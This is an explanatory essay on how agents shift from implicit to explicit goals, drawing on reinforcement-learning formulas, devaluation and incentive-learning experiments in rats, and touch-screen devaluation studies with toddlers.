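# How explicit goals come to drive action in agents that began with implicit ones

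## Implicit and explicit goals

A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour works towards. An agent can be any animal, person, robot or computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A goal is implicit when the behaviour works towards it without relying on an inner picture of it. For example, a newborn baby turns its head and starts to suck when something touches its cheek. This usually gets it milk, whether or not anything in its brain stands for milk. A goal is explicit when the agent has the outcome in mind beforehand and takes each step because it leads there, as a parent does when getting up at three in the morning to warm a bottle for the baby.

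Babies begin with implicit goals and grow into adults who can act on explicit ones, such as warming a bottle. How an agent makes this change, and how its values then connect with its goals, is a question for psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Researchers in these fields often use the same words, especially "value", for different things.

### The basic terms

An **implicit goal** is an outcome that an agent's behaviour tends to produce because selection or learning shaped the behaviour that way, without the agent representing that outcome as a target. A bacterium swimming towards oxygen has an implicit goal, because evolution shaped how it swims. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, but it has no goal, because neither evolution nor training gave it that tendency.

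It can be hard to tell which implicit goal an agent has. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down over the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. The benefit, though, is probably something that accompanies dim light, such as escape from predators. An observer could call either outcome the goal, and Okasha thinks behaviour alone leaves the choice heavily underdetermined. Saying that an agent has an implicit goal is therefore partly a claim about the history that shaped its behaviour, and we shouldn't expect to find the goal represented inside the plankton.

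An **explicit goal** is an outcome that the agent both represents and uses as the target when it chooses or plans its actions. Someone who sticks a note saying "learn Italian" on the fridge but never studies represents an outcome without using it to guide their actions, so it is not an explicit goal in this sense.

The representation need not be conscious or resemble a sentence. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, give the example of a restaurant where customers order by number. When the waiter writes "142" on a slip, the chef cooks Sichuan beef with rice, although no part of the symbol stands for beef or rice. A rat or a neural network could represent a food pellet in this unstructured way.

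A **heuristic** is a learned or inborn rule that links a situation directly to an action, such as reaching for your phone when it buzzes. A **policy** is the complete mapping from situations to actions, so a driver's policy covers what she would do at every junction and in any weather. A policy can consist of many heuristics or result from long calculation.

A **world-model** is an agent's internal representation of how things are and what actions lead to. For example, a resident's mental map of her town lets her find a way home when the usual street is closed. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide such a model into three parts: which situation follows from which action, which outcomes each situation contains, and how much each outcome is worth to the animal. They separate the last two because hunger changes how much a food pellet is worth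 but not where it is.

A **value** is a lasting standard by which an agent judges outcomes and from which it can derive goals. For example, a thrifty person might set a goal of spending no more than £50 on groceries this week, and would still value thrift after the week ended. *Values*, a wiki page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), describes the standard formal treatment of values as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. It calls this treatment an idealisation. The weakest alternative only ranks states from better to worse, and a system's behaviour can fit such a ranking even if the ranking doesn't exist anywhere inside the system. A ranking also isn't enough for choosing between gambles. If turning left changes nothing, while turning right leads to something good or something bad, the agent needs to know how good or bad each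 outcome would be and how likely it is.

The same page points out that an agent's values have to be specified in terms of its world-model. A creature whose model contains nothing like money or stores, for example, cannot value thrift. If the model changes, some of the old values may stop making sense. I would add that new goals may also become possible.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, "value" means the total reward an agent can expect after taking an action or reaching a situation. Calling that number "action value" helps avoid confusion with how good an outcome is to the agent at the moment, which can be called "worth".

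### Representing a goal and sticking to it

Whether an agent represents its goal is a separate question from whether it pursues something over time or chooses afresh at each moment. People who intend to move house can picture the new house, and they also keep working toward the move for months. These two abilities occur together in the agents we know best, which makes it easy to treat them as one. The Alignment Forum post *When we speak about entities 'wanting' things, or having 'goal-directed behaviour'* warns more generally that, because most of the actors we watch closely are built like us, our concepts link things that can occur separately.

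A reflex can continue even after its object is gone. When a greylag goose sees an egg beside its nest, it rolls the egg back with its beak. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen found that if someone removes the egg halfway through, the goose still completes the movement of tucking it under itself. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* uses this observation to show how automatic instinct is. Learned behaviour can continue in a similar way. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) consider the proposal that habits are chunks, sequences of movements that practice has fused into a unit.

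Persistence can also be an illusion. *Portia* spiders appear to survey the ground carefully, then make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Okasha reports experiments suggesting a much simpler process, in which the spider picks its direction at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines, without following a plan.

Conversely, a planner can represent its goal explicitly at every step and still lack commitment. Commitment means keeping an adopted goal or plan without reconsidering it at every moment. For example, a robot might start halfway along a corridor with a charger at each end. At every step it represents both chargers, works out the best route to each, and heads for whichever currently scores higher. If its estimates of the two fluctuate by more than the advantage of being one step closer, it will keep turning round and may run out of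 power before reaching either one.

### Stored and computed action values

An invented example shows what representing an outcome adds to choice. Two agents are in identical boxes, each with a lever and a chain. Pressing the lever yields cheese with probability 0.9, and pulling the chain yields raisins with the same probability. Both agents value cheese at 0.9 and raisins at 0.7.

One agent stores. It keeps a single number for each action and nudges that number after each try:

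Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)]

Here Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the worth of what the agent just received, and α is a small learning rate. With practice, the stored values settle near the average payoffs, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the lever and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for the chain. Learning is noisy, so we can suppose they are 0.8 and 0.6. The agent then presses the lever, because that action has the higher stored value. Choosing by stored values in this way is called **model-free** control.

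The other agent computes. It stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and multiplies when it has to choose:

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, U(o) is the outcome's current value, and the sum is over all outcomes. The sums are 0.81 and 0.63, so this agent also presses the lever. This is **model-based** control, and an observer could not yet tell the two agents apart.

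Both agents then eat cheese away from the lever and chain, and it makes them ill. The worth of cheese drops from 0.9 to 0, while raisins stay at 0.7. Back in the box, the storing agent compares its stored values of 0.8 for the lever and 0.6 for the chain, and presses the lever for cheese it will not eat. Those values have not changed because it has not pressed anything since the illness. The computing agent gets 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the lever and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for the chain, so it pulls the chain.

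The storing agent's implicit goal was cheese. That goal was implicit in the number 0.8, which records that pressing has gone well but contains no information about cheese. In the habit system that Shea and colleagues describe, outcomes matter mainly because they reinforce, or strengthen, an action, and the system keeps only limited information about which reward the action brings.

Given this weakness, it may seem odd that any agent would store. The reason is cost. With two actions and one step the computation is trivial, but in a maze with four exits from every room, looking ten rooms ahead means comparing 4¹⁰ paths, a little over a million. Daw and colleagues describe two ways out: pruning, which explores only some of the paths and may miss a prize or a pitfall, and caching, which stores the results that a search would have produced. For long sequences the usual caching rule is temporal-difference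 learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the stored value of situation s, R is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount on future value. Each visit to a room moves its value towards the reward found there plus the discounted value of the next room, so the effect of a prize spreads backwards through the maze, one visit at a time. The agent never has to look ahead, which is also why it reacts so slowly when the prize goes bad.

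Storing and computing are the ends of a spectrum. A program can search a few steps ahead and use stored values where the search stops. A stored action value also differs somewhat from what psychologists traditionally call a habit, which is a direct link from stimulus to response. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) argues against equating the two because model-free learning depends throughout on the value of past outcomes, while a habit is supposed to be independent of outcomes. The objection seems right, though an agent using either mechanism would keep pressing for the spoiled cheese.

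### What the devaluation test can prove

The cheese example is a simple version of the **devaluation test**, which psychologists have run on rats for decades. The experimenter trains an action, makes its outcome less valuable without letting the agent perform the action, and then, while withholding the outcome, checks whether the agent still acts.

If the test still delivered cheese, the storing agent would also learn to abandon the lever. With a learning rate of 0.1, each press that yielded worthless cheese would cut its number for the lever by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.72, then 0.648, then 0.583. After three presses the lever would rank below the chain, and the agent would switch without ever having represented cheese. Withholding the cheese does not stop this decline, since a press that yields nothing also counts as zero, but the number now falls just as fast in an agent whose cheese is still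 good. Experimenters therefore compare devalued animals with a control group that faces the same empty lever. If the devalued animals press less, the difference must come from combining two facts learned on separate occasions, that the lever gives cheese and that cheese is now bad.

Passing the test is good evidence that something inside the agent distinguishes this outcome from others and that the agent's choice depends on the outcome's current value, but it is weaker evidence of planning than it seems.

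*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) examines an agent that stores a "successor representation", a table of how often it can expect to visit each future situation from its current one. To value an action, the agent multiplies each expected number of visits by the situation's current worth and adds the results. In a one-step box, this is the same sum that the computing agent does. In a maze it is a shortcut, because each entry already summarizes many steps and the agent doesn't have to search through them. Such an agent adjusts at once when a reward loses its worth. It fails many tasks in which the consequences of actions change, as when a barrier closes a familiar passage, because its table is still based on the old route.

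An even simpler mechanism can pass some versions of the test. In the model that Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose, an animal keeps a separate stored value for each type of reward, such as food and water, and adds them up with weights set by its present needs:

V(x) = Σ mᵢ Vᵢ(x)

Vᵢ(x) is the stored value of situation x for reward type i, and mᵢ is the current need for that type. When thirst disappears, its weight mᵢ goes to zero and the animal's preferences shift immediately, without the animal predicting what any action leads to. To pass the cheese test, the agent would need separate entries for cheese and raisins rather than a single entry for "food". It would then be a borderline case of having an explicit goal. It would keep track of what kind of reward lies in a given direction, but it could not take cheese as a target and work out a new way to get it,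 which a general-purpose search can do for any target.

For this reason researchers often add a test that changes the link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes one such test, contingency degradation, in which the experimenter starts giving the reward whether or not the animal acts, and checks whether it acts less. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both the value of the outcome and the causal link. Okasha thinks the causal requirement is too strict, because an animal might act from something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn new causal patterns. That is a fair point about belief and desire in general, but changing the causal link is the more informative test for telling a planner from an agent with a good lookup table.

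Neither test measures persistence. The computing agent passes the devaluation test by doing a single multiplication, and it could stop pursuing the raisins a second later.

Failing a devaluation test is also ambiguous. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that calling an action a habit because devaluation didn't change it means drawing a conclusion from a null result. The animal may instead be confused, have forgotten which action earns which outcome, or have trouble combining its knowledge with its desires.

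An agent that keeps working for devalued food may also still want it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained 107 students to press keys for money and then made one of the outcomes cost them money instead. About two thirds clearly adjusted their behaviour, and three days of training produced no more habit-like behaviour than one. Those who adjusted less also tended to rate the supposedly devalued outcome as more attractive. The correlation between effective devaluation and changed behaviour was 0.32, and the team found weaker correlations (0.20 and 0.28) in data from two earlier studies that had used food. These correlations leave much unexplained, but they are enough to show that some people who seem to be acting out of habit are pursuing something they like.

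### Three questions about any transition

Suppose the storing agent turned, over time, into a computing one. An account of the change would have to answer three questions.

In the box, a stored number carried the implicit goal. In the goose, the carrier is an inherited movement pattern, and in other agents it may be a reflex or the weights of a trained network. The carrier determines what information is available to build on. The agent cannot recover "cheese, nine times in ten" from the number 0.8, so it would have to learn that separately.

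For a goal to become explicit, the agent must form a representation of the outcome itself, separate from the action that leads to it and from the feeling that the action is a good idea. The agent might get this representation from fresh experience of the outcome, from watching its own behaviour and inferring what the behaviour is for, or from a world-model that has become detailed enough to include the outcome.

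An agent with both a habitual and a goal-directed system can compute a value of 0 for pressing a lever and press it anyway. Similarly, a person can drive halfway to the office on a Saturday despite knowing that the plan was to go to the beach. Daw and colleagues propose that the two systems compete for control of action and that the one with the less uncertain estimate wins. Balleine and Dezfouli favour an account in which the systems collaborate, and they note that habits can finish before the goal-directed system has engaged because they are so fast.

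## Rats learning what an outcome is worth

To press a lever for the sake of sugar, a rat has to know that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is worth having. It learns what the lever does by pressing it. Sugar becomes worth more to a rat when it is hungry, and less when it has just been ill after eating sugar. But when the lever is a few steps away from the food, rats often press as if nothing had changed until they have tasted the sugar in their new condition. Psychologists use the term **incentive learning** for finding out what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state.

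### Sugar and sickness

In 1981 Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Adams trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick, and gave a control group pellets and injections at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets. When both groups got the lever back, which no longer delivered pellets, the first group pressed it less than the controls did. By the logic of the devaluation test, their pressing depended on some representation of the pellets.

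The repeated rounds leave two explanations open, because from the second round onwards the rats were also tasting pellets they had begun to dislike. Perhaps each rat learned that sugar predicts sickness, in which case one round should be enough to make it press the lever less. Or perhaps the illness first creates a hidden link between sugar and nausea, and the rat discovers that sugar has become disgusting only when it next tastes some.

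Bernard Balleine and Dickinson separated these possibilities in 1991. They let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water in a single session, then gave them an injection that made them sick, some at once and others after a delay too long to produce an aversion. *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, a set of lecture slides, describes how they split each group again before the test, giving some rats a second taste of the sugar water and others only plain water. Only the rats that had been sick straight after the sugar water and then tasted it again cut their lever pressing.

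So a rat could have an aversion to sugar and still work for it.

### Starting a sequence without finishing it

Robert Rescorla got a different result. In studies from 1992 and 1994, he trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which earned food pellets and the other sugar water. He then made the rats ill once after they consumed one of these foods, and later let them choose between the lever and the chain. Although they had not tasted that food since the illness, they made less use of the one that had earned it.

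Balleine and Dickinson's reply focused on a plastic flap in their boxes, which a rat had to push to reach the food tray after pressing the lever. They had also counted these pushes, and rats made fewer of them after the illness whether or not they had tasted the sugar again. Rescorla's boxes had no flap, so pressing or pulling was the last thing a rat did before collecting its food. Perhaps illness directly affects the last action before a reward, while earlier actions change only after incentive learning.

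*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) tested this idea by having rats perform two actions in order. Half the rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse, so that any difference between the first and last actions could not come from the equipment.

The first experiment used 16 thirsty rats. They practised the sequence for water over 15 sessions, had one session without reward, and then had one half-hour session in which the sequence earned sugar water. Eight rats got lithium chloride immediately after this last session, and the other eight got it six hours later. During the sugar session, both groups were most likely to perform the last action within two seconds after the first. They showed no such pattern in the opposite direction, so they had evidently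 learned the order.

The next day, with no sugar available, the two groups performed the first action in the sequence about equally often, but the rats that had been ill straight after the sugar performed the last action much less than the others. When the sequence produced sugar again in a later session, these rats soon gave up both actions, so the first action could change too.

The second experiment tested whether tasting the sugar water again would be enough to change how often rats performed the first action. Another 16 rats went through similar training, with 12 sessions for water instead of 15, and all of them got the injection right after the sugar session. The next day, the team removed the levers and chains and gave each rat 30 small drinks. Eight rats got sugar water and the other eight got plain water. In the test, the rats that had tasted sugar again performed the first action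 less than the rats that had drunk water. The last action was equally rare in both groups. When sugar later became available, both groups avoided it to the same degree, so it is unlikely that the extra taste had merely strengthened the aversion.

The finding about the first action is more secure. The illness had already reduced the last action, so another taste had less room to reduce it further. Still, the pattern explains how Rescorla and his critics could both be right about their own rats.

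The reason distance from the reward should matter is less clear. Balleine and colleagues consider whether a rat has only a vague idea of the sugar when it starts the sequence and a sharper one as it gets close. That would explain the first experiment, but it's hard to see why tasting the sugar the following day would sharpen the idea attached to the first action. A better version is that the last action is linked to the most noticeable features of sugar, such as sweetness, and the first action to fainter ones. Illness makes the sweetness unappealing at once, and tasting the sugar again makes its other features unappealing too.

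They also consider the possibility that two separate processes are at work. The sight of a lever right next to the reward may excite the rat as a bell excited Pavlov's dogs, and illness may remove that excitement directly. The first action would depend instead on a learned record of what sugar is worth. Evidence from damage to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain involved in motivation, gives this idea some support. Corbit, Muir and Balleine found in 2001 that damaging its outer shell stopped reward cues from boosting rats' actions but left the effect of devaluation intact, while damaging its core did the reverse.

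### A sudden appetite for salt

In the sugar experiments, rats failed to use something their bodies had already registered. By contrast, the rats in Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013) responded immediately to a new bodily need.

Researchers gave 12 rats repeated squirts of salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, through a tube into the mouth. Before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played. Pressing the lever had no effect. A lever on another wall signaled sugar water in the same way, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

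After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, which the animals had presumably never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the third lever. Once their salt balance returned to normal, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever.

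None of these rats had tasted strong salt while needing it. An agent that only stored how past events had turned out would have avoided the lever, because everything that had followed it had been disgusting.

To describe the change, Robinson and Berridge use a model that Zhang, Berridge and colleagues proposed in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Leaving out rewards that come later, it amounts to:

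W = r + log κ

In the formula W = r + ln κ, W is how strongly the cue attracts the animal now, r is the value the animal learned for the cue in the past, and κ (kappa) depends on the current state of its body and brain. When the animal is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its old value. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If lack of salt raises κ to 150, ln κ is about 5, so W becomes about +3 and the rat approaches the lever. Multiplying −2 by a larger positive number instead would only make the lever more repulsive.

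The formula works only if lack of salt raises κ for salt cues alone. If it raised κ for every cue, the third lever's value would go from 0 to 5 and the rats would gnaw that one too. So something in the rat must register that this particular lever predicts saltiness. Robinson and Berridge therefore argue that the rats drew on a sensory memory of the taste, which their lack of salt made attractive.

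This makes the salt lever experiment hard to classify as a case of implicit or explicit goals. The rats apparently represented the outcome, and the representation affected what they did. But gnawing the lever had never produced salt. They were drawn to the lever as a sign of salt, and nothing in the experiment required them to work out how to get any.

### Two routes from a need to an action

Robinson and Berridge note that rats in earlier experiments failed to pursue salt in a new state of need when they had to rely on remembered consequences of their own actions. A bodily need may affect behaviour by two pathways, which would reconcile the two sets of results.

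In one pathway, part of the rat's brain learns from experience to predict how good a whole plan is as the rat considers it. If the rat has drunk sugar water while thirsty, it can learn that sugar water is good when it is thirsty. Later, when it is thirsty and considers pressing the lever that delivers sugar water, the prediction will be high. If it has only drunk sugar water while hungry, it has no experience to base that prediction on.

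The other pathway is inborn. Parts of the brain also make narrow predictions about the body, for instance that salt is about to reach the mouth, and these prepare the animal by making it salivate. The predictions go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, old regions that monitor bodily needs. A circuit there can apply an evolved rule to treat whatever is happening as good if the body lacks salt and salt is coming. This works even if the rat has never experienced salt hunger, but it requires a strong prediction that salt is imminent, and such predictions seem to fade quickly when there is a delay or several steps remain.

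In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew and the rat did not have to do anything to receive it, so the inborn pathway could operate. A rat pressing a lever for sugar still has to walk to the tray, push the flap and drink. By the time it reaches the flap, it may predict sugar in its mouth strongly enough for its body's reaction to stop the rat. This would explain why illness directly affects flap pushing and the other actions just before the reward.

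The explanation fits well, but the experiments differ in other ways. Salt may be a special case, because a lack of it can kill, and animals that had to learn its worth by trial and error might die before they learned it. The rats might also have run slightly short of salt while growing up and enjoyed a salty bit of feed, which would have given them some relevant experience.

A more direct challenge comes from studies in which salt-deprived rats immediately pressed a lever that had once earned salt. Dickinson and a colleague examined this in 1983. Some rats earned salt water by pressing and got plain water for free, while others had the reverse arrangement. When the rats later lacked salt, both groups pressed the lever about equally. Rats that had received more salt in the box pressed more, whether or not pressing had produced it. Apparently the box reminded the rats of salt and made them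 generally eager, and pressing was the obvious thing to do there. Someone who saw only the pressing could easily have mistaken it for a plan to get salt.

People can end up in the same position as the rats in the sugar experiments. *Preference vs Aversion*, a set of lecture notes, recounts how Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time on holiday, enjoyed it, and was later ill after drinking red wine. The next morning he woke up thirsty and walked back to the watermelon stall. His appetite faded only when he saw the red slices, and when he took a bite he found he couldn't stand it.

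The story is puzzling because one mouthful of good melon could hardly have given Dickinson an aversion, yet if he already had one when he woke up, it is strange that he set out to buy melon. The explanation is that the illness had changed how he reacted to the sight and taste of melon, but not how much he valued melon when he planned his morning. He had to encounter melon again before his plans could reflect the aversion.

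Hunger and thirst likewise do not by themselves set the worth of a goal that an animal represents. Dickinson and Balleine found that a rat trained while hungry has to eat the food while full before it learns that the food is worth less when it isn't hungry. The body provides a lasting standard by making sugar taste better or worse depending on the animal's condition, and the animal learns from those tastes what to aim for. This is a very simple form of the connection between values and goals. The two can also fail to match, since a goal can keep reflecting how the standard applied when the animal was in a different condition.

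### From goal to habit

With enough practice, an action can persist even when the animal no longer wants the outcome it first acted to get. Daw and colleagues review experiments in which moderately trained rats stop pressing a lever for devalued food, but extensively trained rats keep pressing out of habit. A moderately trained rat may also keep pressing if it hasn't tasted the food since its devaluation. After both rats taste the food again, the moderately trained one presses less, while the one with the habit usually keeps pressing.

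Brain damage can block either habitual or goal-directed control. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in learned movement, remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, are insensitive to it even after training so short that they would normally still be acting for the outcome. The habit must therefore start forming early in training, while the rat is still acting for the outcome.

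Actions become habits at different rates, and visits to the food tray often stay sensitive to the food's value when lever pressing does not. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had received amphetamine kept pressing for food that illness had devalued. Tray visits still fell to 39% of their earlier level across the devalued groups, compared with 109% in rats whose food had not been devalued, which shows that the aversion was real.

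The amount of training is also a less reliable guide to whether rats act from goals or habit than the usual account suggests. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* tested 23 rats after only five sessions of a task in which the appearance of a lever signalled that it was time to press. Rats trained with grain pellets pressed less after eating their fill of pellets, which looks goal-directed. But when the researchers devalued the pellets by pairing them with illness, the rats kept pressing as if from habit. The two methods gave conflicting results, which a study using only one of them would have missed.

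A habit can still discriminate between situations. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for each signal. After illness had devalued their sugar pellets, they still chose the correct lever and pressed it as much as healthy rats did. They cut back only once the pellets started arriving again. Choosing the right action for the situation is therefore not evidence that an animal has the outcome in mind.

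The shift from goal-directed action to habit has been hard to produce in people. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that extra days of practice made no difference to the students they trained. A few days in a laboratory may be too little practice for a person, or the key presses may have stayed interesting enough to think about. The rat results are therefore weak evidence of how much practice turns a human action into a habit.

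### Control by the less uncertain estimate

Daw and colleagues try to explain most of these findings by proposing that the habit system stores values, the goal-directed system computes them, and whichever estimate is less uncertain controls behavior. Uncertainty here means ignorance, measured as the expected squared error of an estimate. A rat that has pressed a lever a thousand times and been rewarded for half of those presses is quite certain that a press brings a reward half the time.

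Stored values are inaccurate at first, because the habit system learns slowly and bases its estimates on other rough estimates, but they improve with practice. The goal-directed system makes better use of limited experience, but it can't examine every possible future, so each step it looks ahead adds some error. It therefore has the advantage early in training and for actions close to the reward, while the habit system does better for well-practised actions further from it.

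This could also produce incentive learning. In an example with invented numbers, the stored estimate has an uncertainty of 0.02 + 0.4/n after n tries, and the computed estimate has an uncertainty of 0.01 for each step between the action and the sugar. Illness lowers the computed worth of the sugar immediately, but until the rat tastes it again, the computed estimate has an extra 0.01 of uncertainty about how bad the sugar has become. The stored estimate's uncertainty doesn't change, because the habit system stores that uncertainty along with the estimate.

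| Action | Stored estimate | Computed estimate, before tasting again | Computed estimate, after tasting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from sugar, 30 tries | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Three steps from sugar, 30 tries | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| One step from sugar, 100 tries | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Three steps from sugar, 100 tries | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.030 |

When the action is one step from the sugar, the computed estimate is always less uncertain than the habit system's, so the rat holds back as soon as it has been ill. When the action is three steps away and the rat has had 30 tries, the illness shifts control to the habit system, and the rat keeps pressing until tasting the sugar again shifts control back. After 100 tries, the habit system controls the distant action whether or not the rat has tasted the sugar again. The experiments found the same three patterns.

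On Daw and colleagues' account, the rat has already learned that sugar is bad, and tasting it makes the goal-directed system certain enough to take over from the habit system. Balleine and Dickinson hold instead that the goal-directed system is in control all along but assigns sugar the wrong value until the rat tastes it. Daw and colleagues therefore predict that if a researcher disabled the habit system, distant actions would respond to illness at once, whereas on Balleine and Dickinson's view the rat would still need to taste the sugar first.

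The uncertainty account is simpler than its rival because it uses two systems, while the rival needs a third to explain the last action before a reward. The salt experiment makes that simplicity look less valuable. Uncertainty can determine which estimate a rat acts on, but it can't explain how a taste the rat has always hated becomes good. That change requires some inborn mechanism, and it is natural to expect the same mechanism to influence the last step towards sugar. Arbitration by uncertainty could still be the right explanation for practice and habit, even if it is the wrong one for why rats need to taste the sugar.

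### The view that goals come first

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, by the psychologist Randall O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), disputes this way of describing behaviour. It argues that animals usually have a goal already and choose actions because those actions would bring it about, rather than mainly reacting to situations or even predicting what each available action would lead to.

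Part of the argument is that looking ahead from every available action quickly takes too much computation, and it can be easier to start from the desired result and reason backwards. Someone who needs to be at the airport by noon works back to when to leave the house, without imagining everything else they could do that morning. Reasoning backwards helps when few routes lead to the goal, but with many routes it becomes as unmanageable as looking ahead.

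O'Reilly and colleagues also divide mental life into choosing a goal and pursuing it. While choosing, an animal weighs costs and benefits carefully. Once it has chosen, progress towards the goal becomes rewarding in itself, and the animal largely ignores other considerations. This is how a person can hesitate over which film to watch and then sit through a bad one to the end. The theory offers an account of commitment, which the devaluation experiments do not. A lasting lack of progress can make the animal reconsider, but it will generally change its plan before giving up the goal.

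Their evidence for this picture is mostly everyday observation, such as children absorbed in Lego and adults unable to stop playing solitaire, together with a computer model. O'Reilly's *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020) describes the model, in which a simulated rat forages among meat, water, sugar and vegetables. The simulated rat chooses goals based on bodily needs, such as thirst, and learns where to find each one of these items. A real rat seems to have more to learn. It may be thirsty and know where the sugar water is, but still not know that sugar water is good for thirst.

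On both accounts, hunger doesn't automatically create a goal. O'Reilly and colleagues say this is because hunger has to compete with whatever else the animal could pursue. In the incentive learning experiments the obstacle comes earlier, because hunger may not yet have changed how much the animal values the food. O'Reilly and colleagues trace every goal back to biological needs, but they list as an open question how an arbitrary pattern of brain activity comes to motivate an animal towards a particular outcome. The rat experiments suggest part of an answer for food, which can come to motivate an animal through being tasted.

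Whether goals come first depends on what they are compared with. A newly learned action is usually sensitive to its outcome before it becomes a habit, which favours O'Reilly. But O'Reilly and colleagues accept that some actions are habitual, and the brain-damage studies indicate that habits begin to form alongside goal-directed control. The inborn reactions to sweetness, salt and sickness are older than both. They work without any plan and give a rat its first information about what is worth planning for.

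## Toddlers beginning to act for an outcome

Babies learn from the effects of their own movements within months of birth. In a common experiment, researchers run a ribbon from a three-month-old's leg to a mobile above the cot, and the baby soon kicks more. The baby can remember the connection for about a week. It may be kicking to make the mobile move, but it would also kick more if each movement of the mobile just made another kick more likely.

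Even when babies expect an effect, they may not be acting to produce it. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reviews an experiment in which babies of six and eight months could make a picture appear in the middle of a screen by looking at a red disc to one side. They soon looked to the middle before the picture appeared. But a simulated baby that learned only from reward did the same, because it had received its reward there. Psychologists turned to the devaluation test to find out when children start choosing actions for their outcomes.

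### Cartoons on a touch screen

In 2008 Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues Klossek and Russell adapted the test for children between about eighteen months and four years old. Each child learned to move two icons on a touch screen. Each icon played clips from a different cartoon series. The researchers then took the icons away and showed clips from one series again and again, so that it lost some of its appeal. When the icons came back, moving them no longer played any clips.

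The study compared children aged 16 to 27 months, 27 to 37 months and 37 to 48 months. The two older groups favoured the icon that had played the fresher cartoon. The youngest group did not, although they also preferred the fresher cartoon and chose the action that played it when clips were available.

So the youngest toddlers could perform both actions and liked one result better, but their preference didn't affect what they did until they saw the results again. The storing agent in the cheese example has the same limitation.

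The study can't show the exact age at which the change happens, because the youngest group included children who were already two. It also gave some children little chance to show a preference. During training, a single response had always played a clip, and many children gave up almost immediately when the clips stopped.

Perhaps two icons and two cartoons were also too much for the youngest to track. In 2009, Kenward and colleagues tried a simpler version, with one action and one effect, and made the effect more attractive instead of less. They tested children of 14, 19 and 24 months. All three ages learned the action and responded to the change in the effect's appeal, but even in this simpler task, only the 24-month-olds then performed the action more than children whose effect had stayed the same.

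### Training two actions together or apart

Klossek, Yu and Dickinson found in 2011 that whether three-year-olds passed the test depended on how they had learned the actions. If children became able to act for outcomes at about two and kept that ability, how they learned the actions should not matter. They tested 42 children aged three and four at nurseries around Cambridge, in two groups of 21. The children touched a red or a green butterfly to play eleven-second cartoon clips, and each clip took between one and five touches.

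One group always saw both butterflies and could choose between them. The other group saw one butterfly at a time, in a mixed order, and touched it until its clip played. Both groups watched about ten clips from each cartoon. The researchers then played three clips from one cartoon five times each, which took about three and a half minutes. Afterward, they showed every child both butterflies for a minute without playing any clips.

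Children who had trained with a choice touched the butterfly linked to the fresher cartoon more often than the other one, while those who had trained with one butterfly at a time touched both at similar rates. The preference in the choice group was fairly large, with a partial eta squared of about 0.25, calculated from the published test statistics. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for, once other effects are set aside. The difference between the groups was smaller, at about 0.10, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

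Seeing two butterflies in the test doesn't seem to have confused the children who had trained with one. Both groups touched the butterfly for the fresher cartoon at nearly the same rate, 0.35 and 0.32 times a second.

*Training Effects*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Dickinson's explanation, which is that to learn that an action causes an outcome, an agent also needs to see what happens when it doesn't act. A child who chose the green butterfly saw that the red butterfly's cartoon did not play. A child with only the red butterfly on screen kept touching it until the cartoon came, and so never saw that the cartoon doesn't play when the butterfly isn't touched. The explanation may also be more mundane, since with only one butterfly on screen, knowing which cartoon comes next makes no difference to what a child should do.

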